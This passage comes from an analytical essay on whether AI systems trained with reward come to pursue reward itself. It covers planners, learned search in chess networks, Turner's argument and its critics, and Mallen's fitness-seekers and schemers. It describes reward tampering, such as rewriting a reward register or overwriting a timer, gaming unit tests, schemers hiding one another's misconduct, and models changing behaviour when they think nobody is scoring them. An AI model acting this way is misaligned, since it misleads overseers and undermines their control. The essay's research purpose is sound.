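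Dreamer 4 was further removed from real reward, because it never acted in the real environment during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it from a fixed set of recordings to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The world model learned from the recordings first. The policy then learned to imitate the recorded players, while another part of the network learned to predict reward. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model improved the policy "to maximize the learned reward model", with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour. If the reward model had wrongly predicted reward for collecting some other shiny block, this last phase would have trained the policy to collect those blocks.

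### Searching afresh and storing the results

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives names to the two ways of using computation. Direct optimisation works out the best answer afresh for each situation $s$:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,\hat G(s,a).$$

Amortised optimisation learns a function $f_\phi$ from situations $s_i$ with known good answers $a_i$, then applies it to new situations:

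$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\bigl(f_\phi(s_i),\,a_i\bigr), \qquad a = f_{\phi^*}(s).$$

Here $L$ is a penalty for giving a different answer from the one in the data. The word "amortised" is borrowed from accounting because learning the function takes a lot of computation, which is then spread over every later use. In reinforcement learning there is normally no list of correct actions, so the algorithm must construct a training signal from the rewards.

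Extra computing power affects planners and the networks that imitate them differently. Suppose a planner that searches to depth 3 faces the register and works at every step. A network trained on its choices will also learn to work, and a larger network will only copy the planner more exactly. But if the planner gets enough time to search to depth 6, it will rewrite the register. Millidge makes the point for the limit of infinite computing power, where the direct optimiser finds the best solution to its problem and the amortised one matches the distribution of solutions in its data.

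Most practical planners combine direct search with an amortised system. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of past searches, and each new search uses the network to choose and evaluate branches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. They suggested that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs from a generative model, adds a small direct search to an amortised system.

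### Search inside trained networks

A network that stores the results of search might also learn to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls a trained model that does this a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. The base optimiser is gradient descent, the training algorithm, which selects parameters by the base objective, such as high reward. The learned optimiser may search for something different, such as a way to reach red things in the earlier example.

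Millidge doubted that powerful search would easily form within one pass through current networks, because a pass has a fixed number of stages and no loops or branches. A search could more easily run over several passes, as when a language model writes text and then reads it back.

The most detailed evidence on single passes comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They removed its tree search and studied the policy network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, ran the network on both boards, and copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run.

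The square where the player would land two half-moves later, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Interfering with it in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square where the boards differed, had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe could also read the later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, at least in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position.

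*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it processed alternative lines of play. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

An agent can also learn to plan without imitating a planner. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent built without a separate world model or search procedure. They found plans in its internal representations and showed that intervening on them affected its behaviour. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. The agent's planning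 method closely resembled a search that works forwards and backwards in parallel.

Still, a network can find a good plan and then do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the internal numbers at each layer of Leela's network into the move it would have played from there. In 8,648 puzzles from one large collection, the right move appeared at some middle layer but not at the output. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose.

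The later layers had shifted towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. So Leela's network contains something like search but doesn't reliably choose the move the search favours. Evidence that a network has learned to search falls short of evidence that it maximises reward, because other learned preferences can override the search, and the search's objective might not be reward.

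### Two designs for general planners

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a planner as the basis for general AI in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how it would change under possible actions. A cost module scores each predicted state, and lower scores are better. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, does not change with training. The other part, a trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. An actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost, carries out the first action or first few, and plans again. This planner is a reward maximiser, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.

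The design also has a quick mode, in which a policy acts without search. The planner can train that policy on its own solutions, so that the policy can then do tasks that once needed planning. LeCun's system would therefore be another hybrid of direct and amortised optimisation, though one that uses search for new tasks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a less orderly planner. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that future general AI may well use the same broad learning principles as the human brain. He thinks the cortex and some other brain regions learn almost everything within a lifetime, while innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards, for example when a hungry person eats. The learning regions build a world model and generate thoughts, including plans, and a learned critic evaluates each thought. A person might think of walking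 to the bakery, like the idea, then remember that it's raining and switch to another idea. In an AI of this type, a reward function written in code would replace the innate circuits, and the AI would keep learning as it acted.

Byrnes calls this actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. It need not compare a whole tree of futures at once, since a plan can survive simply because the critic rates it well when it comes up. The critic's ratings derive from past rewards, so the agent pursues what its critic currently favours, and that might not be the course with the most reward. (Byrnes also argues that the usual kinds of reward function would lead such an AI to scheme.)

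### Who is building them in 2026

David Silver, a central figure in the work on AlphaZero and MuZero, has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and is pursuing learning by trial and error instead. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called for agents that learn from their own experience over months or years and use world models to predict the results of their actions.

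By April 2026, the company had raised 1.1 billion dollars to build a "superlearner" that would discover knowledge without large collections of human data (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) put the company's value at 5 billion dollars and said it planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems to reach superintelligence. Those methods would suit a machine that searches at every step, as MuZero does, but the company's emphasis on learning from experience would fit a trained policy just as well.

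LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion. AMI says it aims to build systems that understand the world, remember, "can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe" (quoted in The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Its world models are meant to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail. Such a model is one of the components LeCun's 2022 design needs. LeCun has given no firm date for AMI's first world model.

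Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, even a very capable planner will maximise an estimate that is wrong in places, and the errors that affect its choices will change as it learns.

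## Whether a policy trained on reward comes to want reward

Planners use predicted reward every time they choose an action. A policy trained by policy gradient may choose actions without using reward at all, because reward affects it only during training, by changing its parameters after it has acted. Whether the policy ends up pursuing reward depends on the decision process those changes produce.

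### What the policy gradient reinforces

Let $\tau$ be a whole episode, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last, and let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be its probability when the policy has parameters $\theta$. The expected return is an average over all possible episodes:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. The parameters affect how probable an episode is but not how much reward it contains, so

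$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau).$$

Nobody can add this up over every possible episode. But the gradient of $\log P$ is $\nabla P / P$, so we can replace $\nabla P$ with $P\,\nabla \log P$. The sum then becomes an average, which the algorithm can estimate by running the policy a number of times:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\bigr].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't contain $\theta$:

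$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[G(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

The algorithm makes the actions the policy took more probable, in proportion to the return. In practice, it credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. It also subtracts a baseline, such as the average return, so that a better-than-average episode raises the probabilities of its actions and a worse one lowers them. The method is model-free, meaning it doesn't require a model of how the environment works. REINFORCE is the basic version, and PPO, a common later version, limits how much one update can change the policy.

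The training algorithm uses the return to update the policy, but the return is not part of the policy, which may not even receive reward as an input. An action the policy never tries gets no credit, however much reward it would have brought.

In the register example with ten steps, suppose the policy makes one choice per episode: it rewrites the register first, for a return of 9, or works throughout, for an average return of 8. Let $p$ be its probability of rewriting, and let the baseline be 8. A working episode then changes nothing on average. A rewriting episode raises the log odds of rewriting by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since a share $p$ of episodes contain a rewrite, the average change per episode is $\eta\,p(1-p)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the starting probability decides almost everything:

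| Starting probability of rewriting | Expected tries in 10,000 episodes, before any learning | Chance of at least one try | Episodes until rewriting reaches 50%, following the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | nearly 100% | 1,100 |

The reward is the same in every row. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer", meaning that what a model learns can depend heavily on which strategies it tries early.

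A policy that has learned to rewrite the register that stores its reward may still have learned something very narrow, such as writing a 1 to a particular memory address at the first step. If somebody moved the register, that policy would keep writing to the old address, whereas a reward maximiser would look for the new one if it could find out about the move.

### Turner's argument, and where it applies

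Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a "reward optimizer", a policy that would choose reward over completing the task. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO.

Turner's central premise is that reward shapes an agent by strengthening what it was already doing. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network computes where the rubbish is and how to grip it, and the updates strengthen those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. But no update has strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button, and pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press it again, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

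Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but in November 2022 he corrected this, saying it isn't true in general. The policy gradient tends to make a rewarded action more probable in similar situations, but we can't tell from this which computation inside the network will produce the action from then on.

Model-based methods are the obvious exception to the premise. Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, though he doubts that reinforcement learning will produce anything like it. Jacob Cannell, commenting on the essay, extends the exception to agents much less idealised than AIXI. Turner had described an agent that avoids a tempting reward because it foresees how the resulting update would change its later behaviour. Cannell says that such an agent must already have a model of the future, and that it would be odd for the model to cover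 updates but not reward. Turner answers that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before anyone knew that brains had reward circuitry.

The boundary between the two kinds of method is also less firm than the restriction suggests, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that responds to reward while it runs. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the developers occasionally swap them. A network without memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after a swap until further training changes its parameters. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn during training to switch levers after a run of zeros, and can then do so without any change to its parameters. This second network uses reward as evidence, though it might still be following a simple rule like "switch after five zeros", which involves no calculation of expected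 return. Even so, policy-gradient training can clearly produce more than fixed habits.

### Selection for whatever goes with reward

Many people expect reward-seeking for the simpler reason that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans aim at genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it. Humans mostly aim at other things. His example of the agent with the red goal also counts against the inference.

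The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

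The CoinRun agent gave up reward to reach the end of the level, where the reward used to be. This is good evidence that a policy can pursue a correlate of reward, but weaker evidence about agents that understand how their reward arises. The agent had no way to learn that its reward had come from the coin and not from reaching the end of the level. A reward maximiser that mistakenly believed the reward came from reaching the end would have behaved the same way.

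Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Turner's essay that once a system has a sophisticated picture of the world, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time. He also considers the comparison with humans weak evidence, because human brains seem to contain much more than a search for high-reward policies.

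The strength of Christiano's argument depends on how often reward diverges from the task during training. Lukas Finnveden distinguishes two cases in the same discussion. If the reward is almost perfect except when an AI seizes control of it, a policy that aims at the task loses no reward in ordinary training. If the reward always deviates a little from the task, as human ratings do, a policy that aims at what the rater will like can nearly always score slightly higher.

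We can estimate the strength of this pressure with the same calculation we used for the register. Suppose a grader marks 2% of correct answers wrong, and a policy that thinks about the grader avoids those failures, earning an average of 1 while a policy that doesn't earns 0.98. At the same learning rate, a habit of thinking about the grader that starts at 1% would need about 54,000 episodes to reach 50%. That is fifty times as long as the rewrite took, but still not an unreasonable amount of training. Steven Byrnes, also replying there, accepts the point when other things are equal, but notes that they often aren't, because regularisation, which penalises some settings of the parameters, can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

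### Convergence and exploration

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy with the highest possible return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation. If one situation brings a large reward, repeated updates raise the values of the situations that lead to it, then the situations before those, until they reach the agent's current situation. A method like this would find the rewrite if it were applied to the register.

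Turner argues that real agents never meet the conditions of these theorems. He points out that if the theorems' guarantee applied to people, a person would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. This doesn't happen, because nobody tries everything, and an agent that did would soon destroy itself.

Christiano replies that incomplete exploration isn't enough to make an agent learn to pursue the task instead of reward. He says the two would also have to match perfectly in the situations the agent does meet, which is an extremely strong condition. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that if reward and task go together in the first few episodes, the agent may come to favour the task, reward, or some of each, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly favours the task, and understands its situation, could then avoid experiences that would change this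 preference. Richard Ngo adds that an agent can acquire other goals without deliberately avoiding anything, simply because training hasn't converged yet.

I find Byrnes and Ngo

 more convincing about rare opportunities. A policy that starts in the top row of the register table will probably work through its whole training run, even though rewriting would have brought more reward in every episode. Christiano's reply has more force against small errors in grading, which a policy meets all the time without exploring anything unusual.

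Turner also argues that a capable agent would refuse to become a reward optimiser. If a robot steers towards tidy rooms and knows that pressing the button would make it care about the button, it can foresee that the rooms would then stay untidy, so it leaves the button alone. For this to work, the robot has to acquire the goal of tidy rooms and learn what the button does before it presses the button by accident. Turner accepts this, and advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can model the effects of pressing it.

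His evidence from humans is mixed. He thinks most people avoid artificial pleasure because their other values oppose it. But he also guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He expects generally intelligent agents to value reward too, but more weakly than other things.

### Turner's revision

Since then, language models have often scored well by unintended means, such as hard-coding the outputs a unit test expects. Turner's later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, classes this as specification gaming, in which the model finds a bad solution that scores well. The 2022 argument was instead about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

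He still holds his main claims, that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that in realistic training a reward function does not represent a goal. He also still thinks that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily optimise the reward signal, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its own reward function.

But he withdraws one of his arguments, that an agent would acquire other goals before it understood reward, much as people come to value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward and graders before it gives its first graded answer. Thoughts about reward can then occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and updates can strengthen them. Pretraining may therefore move a policy from the top row of the register table towards the bottom one.

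Turner gives two further reasons for considering reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining data contains the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI might do the same. Giving language models chosen priorities has also proved easier than he expected, so developers could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to.

He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. A published result would prove him wrong if it showed a trained system that

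- chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks;
- acquired this behaviour from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward and no training on examples of doing so;
- tried to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is that the behaviour comes from stories about AI. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour did not come from those stories, perhaps by reproducing it in a model trained on no text about AI.

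These tests are stricter than the 2022 definition. A model that always chose to please the grader over doing the task, but never interfered with the grader, would count as a reward optimiser under the definition but would not contradict the first prediction. Turner acknowledges part of the difficulty, saying that nobody can yet reliably tell why a model took an action, and that a model that writes about getting higher reward may only mean doing well.

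Commenters on the later essay raise cases in between. One describes OpenAI's model o3 as strongly inclined to "solve the task", meaning something closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, but doubts that it would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another mentions a model that was supposed to speed up a program and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. This was tampering if the timer is part of the reward process, but specification gaming if the timer is only a sensor that supplies a reading to that process.

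### When thinking about the grader pays

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, asks when training would favour reasoning about reward over skills that never refer to it. For each training environment (a type of task with its own grader), let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward, $s$ its average reward when it does, and $l$ its average reward when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

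$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l .$$

If $s$ and $l$ are fixed, a policy gradient changes the log odds of $p$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s-l)$, so reward-seeking grows only while $s$ exceeds $l$. This is the same calculation as in the register example, with $s-l$ replacing the one-point difference between rewriting and working. But both skills improve with practice, and when $p$ is small the model mostly practises the skill it uses when not seeking reward.

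Suppose that $p$ starts at 1%, that reasoning about reward earns 0.8 and ordinary skill 0.5, and that ordinary skill catches up after 1,000 episodes. Even if the gap stayed at 0.3 until then, $p$ would rise only to about 1.4% at the learning rate used earlier. It would then stop growing, so reward-seeking would remain rare despite its initial advantage.

Suppose instead that the model trains in ten such environments at once, and that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while ordinary skills don't transfer at all. Each environment then strengthens the same habit, so $p$ passes 50% after about 360 episodes in each, well before ordinary skill catches up. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in its simulations too. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If this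 carries over to real training, the wide range of tasks on which developers now train language models would favour reward-seeking.

That condition is far from certain. The essay treats every episode as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one skill never improves the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic. One reader also objects that the model ignores the extra effort of reasoning about reward. If this reasoning only works on top of ordinary skill in each task, it may be more effective to train the skill alone. The essay proposes experiments on small language models to measure these quantities directly.

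### Different motives with the same score

If a model does have some general drive to do well in training, reward is only one of the things it could be pursuing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen, analyses the possibilities with what Mallen calls the behavioural selection model, which traces how a motive comes to influence a deployed AI. An action leads to reward, reward strengthens whatever produced the action, and the strengthened patterns then control the model's behaviour in use. A motive that leads to success along this chain will tend to survive.

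Several very different kinds of motive can do so almost equally well:

- Fitness-seekers pursue some link in the chain itself, such as reward or deployment.
- Schemers pursue something that being deployed would help them get, such as long-term power, and perform well in training for that reason.
- A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives and habits that happen to add up to high reward.

If overseers catch every rewrite of the register and cut off all further reward, a model of any of these kinds will work at every step. Their training records would be identical, so reward alone can't have selected between them. The outcome depends on other influences on training, which Mallen calls implicit priors. A single goal that applies to every task may have an advantage over a kludge, because training strengthens it in every context. A schemer also has such a goal, but it must also reason about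 why performing well serves that goal, and this reasoning might weaken if training never requires it. Mallen presents these as reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously, but says they are far from certain to arise.

Mallen distinguishes three main kinds of fitness-seeker. One seeks the reward for the whole episode. Another seeks the return that training credits to its current action, and cares about other actions in the episode only for their effect on that return. The third wants its own pattern of behaviour to be deployed, and will give up reward to achieve this.

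Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, each action's return then equals that final reward, so a policy that seeks the final reward behaves the same as one that seeks a high return for each action. Their behaviour diverges if an overseer also scores individual steps. Suppose a shortcut raises the expected final reward by 0.3, while an honest step receives 0.5 in approval that counts only towards that step's return. The policy seeking the final reward takes the shortcut, and the one seeking single-action return takes the honest step.

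Seeking deployment leads to different behaviour from both when a high reward would expose the model. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In the register example, developers could promise not to interfere during the ten steps but say they will retrain any model that rewrites the register.

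| What the model seeks | One reward at the end | Shortcut or approved step | Register, with retraining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the episode | Scores well | Shortcut | Rewrites |
| Return on the current action | Scores well | Approved step | Rewrites |
| Deployment | Scores well | Approved step | Works |

The last column assumes that the model believes the developers. If it suspects that they will interrupt the rewrite, even a model that seeks episode reward may decide to work. If developers repeatedly train against models that fail such tests, they may teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer, or end up with a model that passes because it seeks deployment.

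Details of the training algorithm can also prevent the behaviour with the highest expected return from surviving training. PPO typically limits the change in an action's probability to about 20% per update, so beyond some point a higher return brings no extra reinforcement. Suppose reinforcement stops growing at a return of 5, and a model can choose between a certain 5 and a 10% chance of 100. The gamble has twice the expected return, but it brings the maximum reinforcement only one time in ten. Training would therefore favour a model that takes the certain 5 over one that maximises expected return.

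Models that seek episode reward also differ from schemers in how they would treat other copies of themselves. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, notes that such a model cares only about the reward for its own episode, so it would readily report another copy's misconduct if doing so earned it reward. Schemers with a shared long-term goal would have a reason to hide each other's misconduct. Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives, including fitness-seeking and others that may be harmless.

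It's unclear what a model that seeks episode reward would do once it is in use and no reward is coming. Mallen suggests it might act on any remaining chance that it is still in training, because a model that stopped seeking reward whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Alternatively, its other motives might take over as it became more confident that nobody was scoring it. Developers may also keep training the model while people use it, in which case it could still earn reward.

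## What generative models optimise

A base model receives no reward at any point, so it gets no practice at seeking one. Its training lowers the prediction loss instead. For a text made of the items $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the item that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6.

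The same opening can continue in different ways in different texts. If item $x$ follows it with true frequency $p(x)$, the average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)\;=\;-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)\;+\;\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model gives every continuation, including the bad ones, its true conditional probability.

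Suppose that 1% of the workers in a set of records rewrote the register at the first step and the rest worked throughout, and that nothing in the records identifies which workers did which.

| Model's probability of rewriting | Average loss at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 0.127 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 99% | 4.559 |

The returns of 8 and 9 appear nowhere in this calculation. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the ideal imitator copies the frequency in its data, so it rewrites the register 1% of the time on a run of any length. (If the workers themselves rewrote more often on long runs, the imitator would copy that too, but the interest in reward would be theirs.)

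A real network only approximates this minimum. The loss also averages over situations in the training data, so two models with the same loss can behave very differently in a situation the data hardly covers.

### The simulator and its characters

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes such a model as a simulator, meaning a rule for what comes next. When a program applies the rule repeatedly, it produces text, and the essay calls the characters in that text simulacra. Many people have since adopted this way of thinking.

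The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so one student's failure doesn't show that the laws rule out passing. Similarly, a model can answer a question wrongly with one prompt and correctly with another, so a test with a single prompt is weak evidence of the model's limits.

The characters a generative model writes can have goals even though the model is trained only to predict. Conjecture calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis, which says that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own power. Two generals in one story can want opposite things, and the model may write the defeat of either. A single goal would also describe the training data poorly, because the people in it rarely act optimally, their aims conflict from one text to the next,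 and many details, such as the year in a timestamp, don't serve anyone's goal.

This complicates the question of what a generative model computes when it acts, because a base model can produce a planner. If a prompt introduces an engineer who always cheats, the likely continuation may have her compare 9 with 8 and decide to rewrite the register. That comparison is in the text, and it determines what she does next. If a program carries out the commands she types, the register changes, whether or not anything in the model apart from the character has a goal.

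### Copying behaviour and choosing it

Steven Byrnes (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* by asking how an AI can do anything difficult. He argues that random actions would almost never succeed, and that only two explanations work in practice. One is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants some future result and searches for actions that will bring it about. The other is imitative learning, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does that. He puts reinforcement learning agents and planners in the first group and today's language models mostly in the second.

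In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes how pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the data is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a". The paper contrasts this with how people learn from one another. Someone who sees Ahmed queue and then get ice cream learns where the queue leads, but joins it only if they want ice cream or want to be like Ahmed. A pretrained model copies its data without any such desire, including the mistakes. A network that predicts grandmasters' chess moves should reproduce their typical blunders, whereas AlphaZero plays to win from every position.

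Byrnes gives a rough, partly invented example of how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. A model might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training. Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. This is a fair measure of where the ability comes from, but a weaker guide to which behaviour users will see, because the 300-fold increase from later training could just as well favour cheating as correct proofs. Byrnes expects the comparison to become less reassuring if developers greatly expand the later training on reward.

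Conjecture argues that a generative model can outperform the best examples in its training data, because it can learn the structure behind all the data together. Byrnes thinks current models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between, at least when the subject is absent from the training data. One reader objects that a perfect imitator of humans would invent things as humans do. That seems true of an ideal predictor, but Byrnes's claim is about the models people actually train. If a model did learn to reproduce the process of discovery, it would presumably have to reproduce the goal-directed thinking involved.

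### Asking an imitator for a high return

An imitator can come to favour rewarding actions without being trained to maximise reward. For example, a model could learn to predict a worker's actions from records that each begin with the total return. Someone could then prompt it for rewarding actions by writing a high return at the top of a blank record and letting the model continue. The Decision Transformer works roughly this way. It learns from recorded episodes that list the return still to come before each action, and its users set that number to the return they want.

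Bayes' rule gives the ideal imitator's behaviour:

$$P(\text{rewrite}\mid G\ge g)=\frac{P(\text{rewrite})\;P(G\ge g\mid\text{rewrite})}{P(G\ge g)}.$$

Over ten steps, a worker who rewrites first always scores 9 points, while one who works steadily scores 9 or 10 in 37.6% of runs. If 1% of workers rewrote first, they would make up $0.01/(0.01+0.99\times0.376)$, or about 2.6%, of those who scored at least 9. On longer runs, asking for all but one of the possible points raises this share much more.

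| Steps ($m$) | Honest runs that score at least $m-1$ | Chance of rewriting, given that score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 38% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 13% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 49% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 98% |
| 100 | 5 in a billion | over 99.9999% |

At 100 steps the model still only predicts, but it now predicts what a worker who scored at least 99 did. Honest work almost never scores that high, so the model can predict tampering even if the request doesn't mention it.

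A conditioned imitator can also behave quite unlike a maximiser. If it is conditioned on scoring the full 10 in ten steps, it never rewrites the register, because rewriting uses up a step and so never brings more than 9. It works throughout and averages 8, whereas a reward maximiser would rewrite the register and get 9. The imitator averages less than 10 because the workers who scored 10 were lucky, and copying their actions does not reproduce their luck.

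Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, work out the general relation. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the recorded behaviour included action $a$ in situation $s$, the ideal imitator conditioned on an outcome $e$ follows

$$\pi(a\mid s,e)\;\propto\;Q(s,a,e)\,\beta(a\mid s).$$

Here $Q$ measures how likely the outcome is to follow the action, giving less weight to later occurrences. A maximiser would always take the action with the highest $Q$. The imitator multiplies $Q$ by the action's frequency in the data, so a rare action stays fairly rare unless it is far more likely to succeed. In the ten-step register, rewriting is 2.7 times as likely as work to bring at least 9, so conditioning on that outcome multiplies the odds of rewriting by 2.7. The chance of reaching 9 rises only from 38.2% to 39.2%, although an agent that always rewrote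 would reach it every time.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes the outcome less likely than it was under the recorded behaviour as a whole. But a system that already knows how to pursue several tasks can get worse at them, because the method first pools the data from all the tasks. For example, suppose the left lever releases a red ball 60% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and the right lever does the reverse. A robot asked for either colour pulls the better lever 90% of the time, so it succeeds 58% of the time. If requests for the two colours are equally common, the pooled records contain equal numbers of left and right pulls. A new robot that imitates only the pulls that released a red ball will pull the left lever 60% of the time, so it will get a red ball only 52% of the time. In the paper's own example, performance falls by about 13%. A bigger network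 or more data wouldn't help, because the loss comes from the pooling.

The result changes if the system always aims for the same success and retrains on its own new episodes. Eysenbach and colleagues show that a version of this procedure is equivalent to an older reinforcement learning method that does optimise expected return. In the ten-step register, each round of asking for at least 9 and imitating the results multiplies the odds of rewriting by 2.7. The probability of rewriting passes 50% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Repeated steps of pure imitation can therefore produce a policy that almost always takes the rewarding action.

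### Predictions that change what they predict

Conjecture argues that pretraining gives a language model no reason to make its future text more predictable, improve itself or prevent its own shutdown. Some people have suggested that a language model is an agent whose goal is accurate prediction, and Conjecture points out that such an agent would try to do all three, since they would help it predict. But in pretraining, a model's outputs never become part of the text it learns from. If it gives "the" a high probability at every position, the document stays the same, so the loss goes up and later predictions get no easier.

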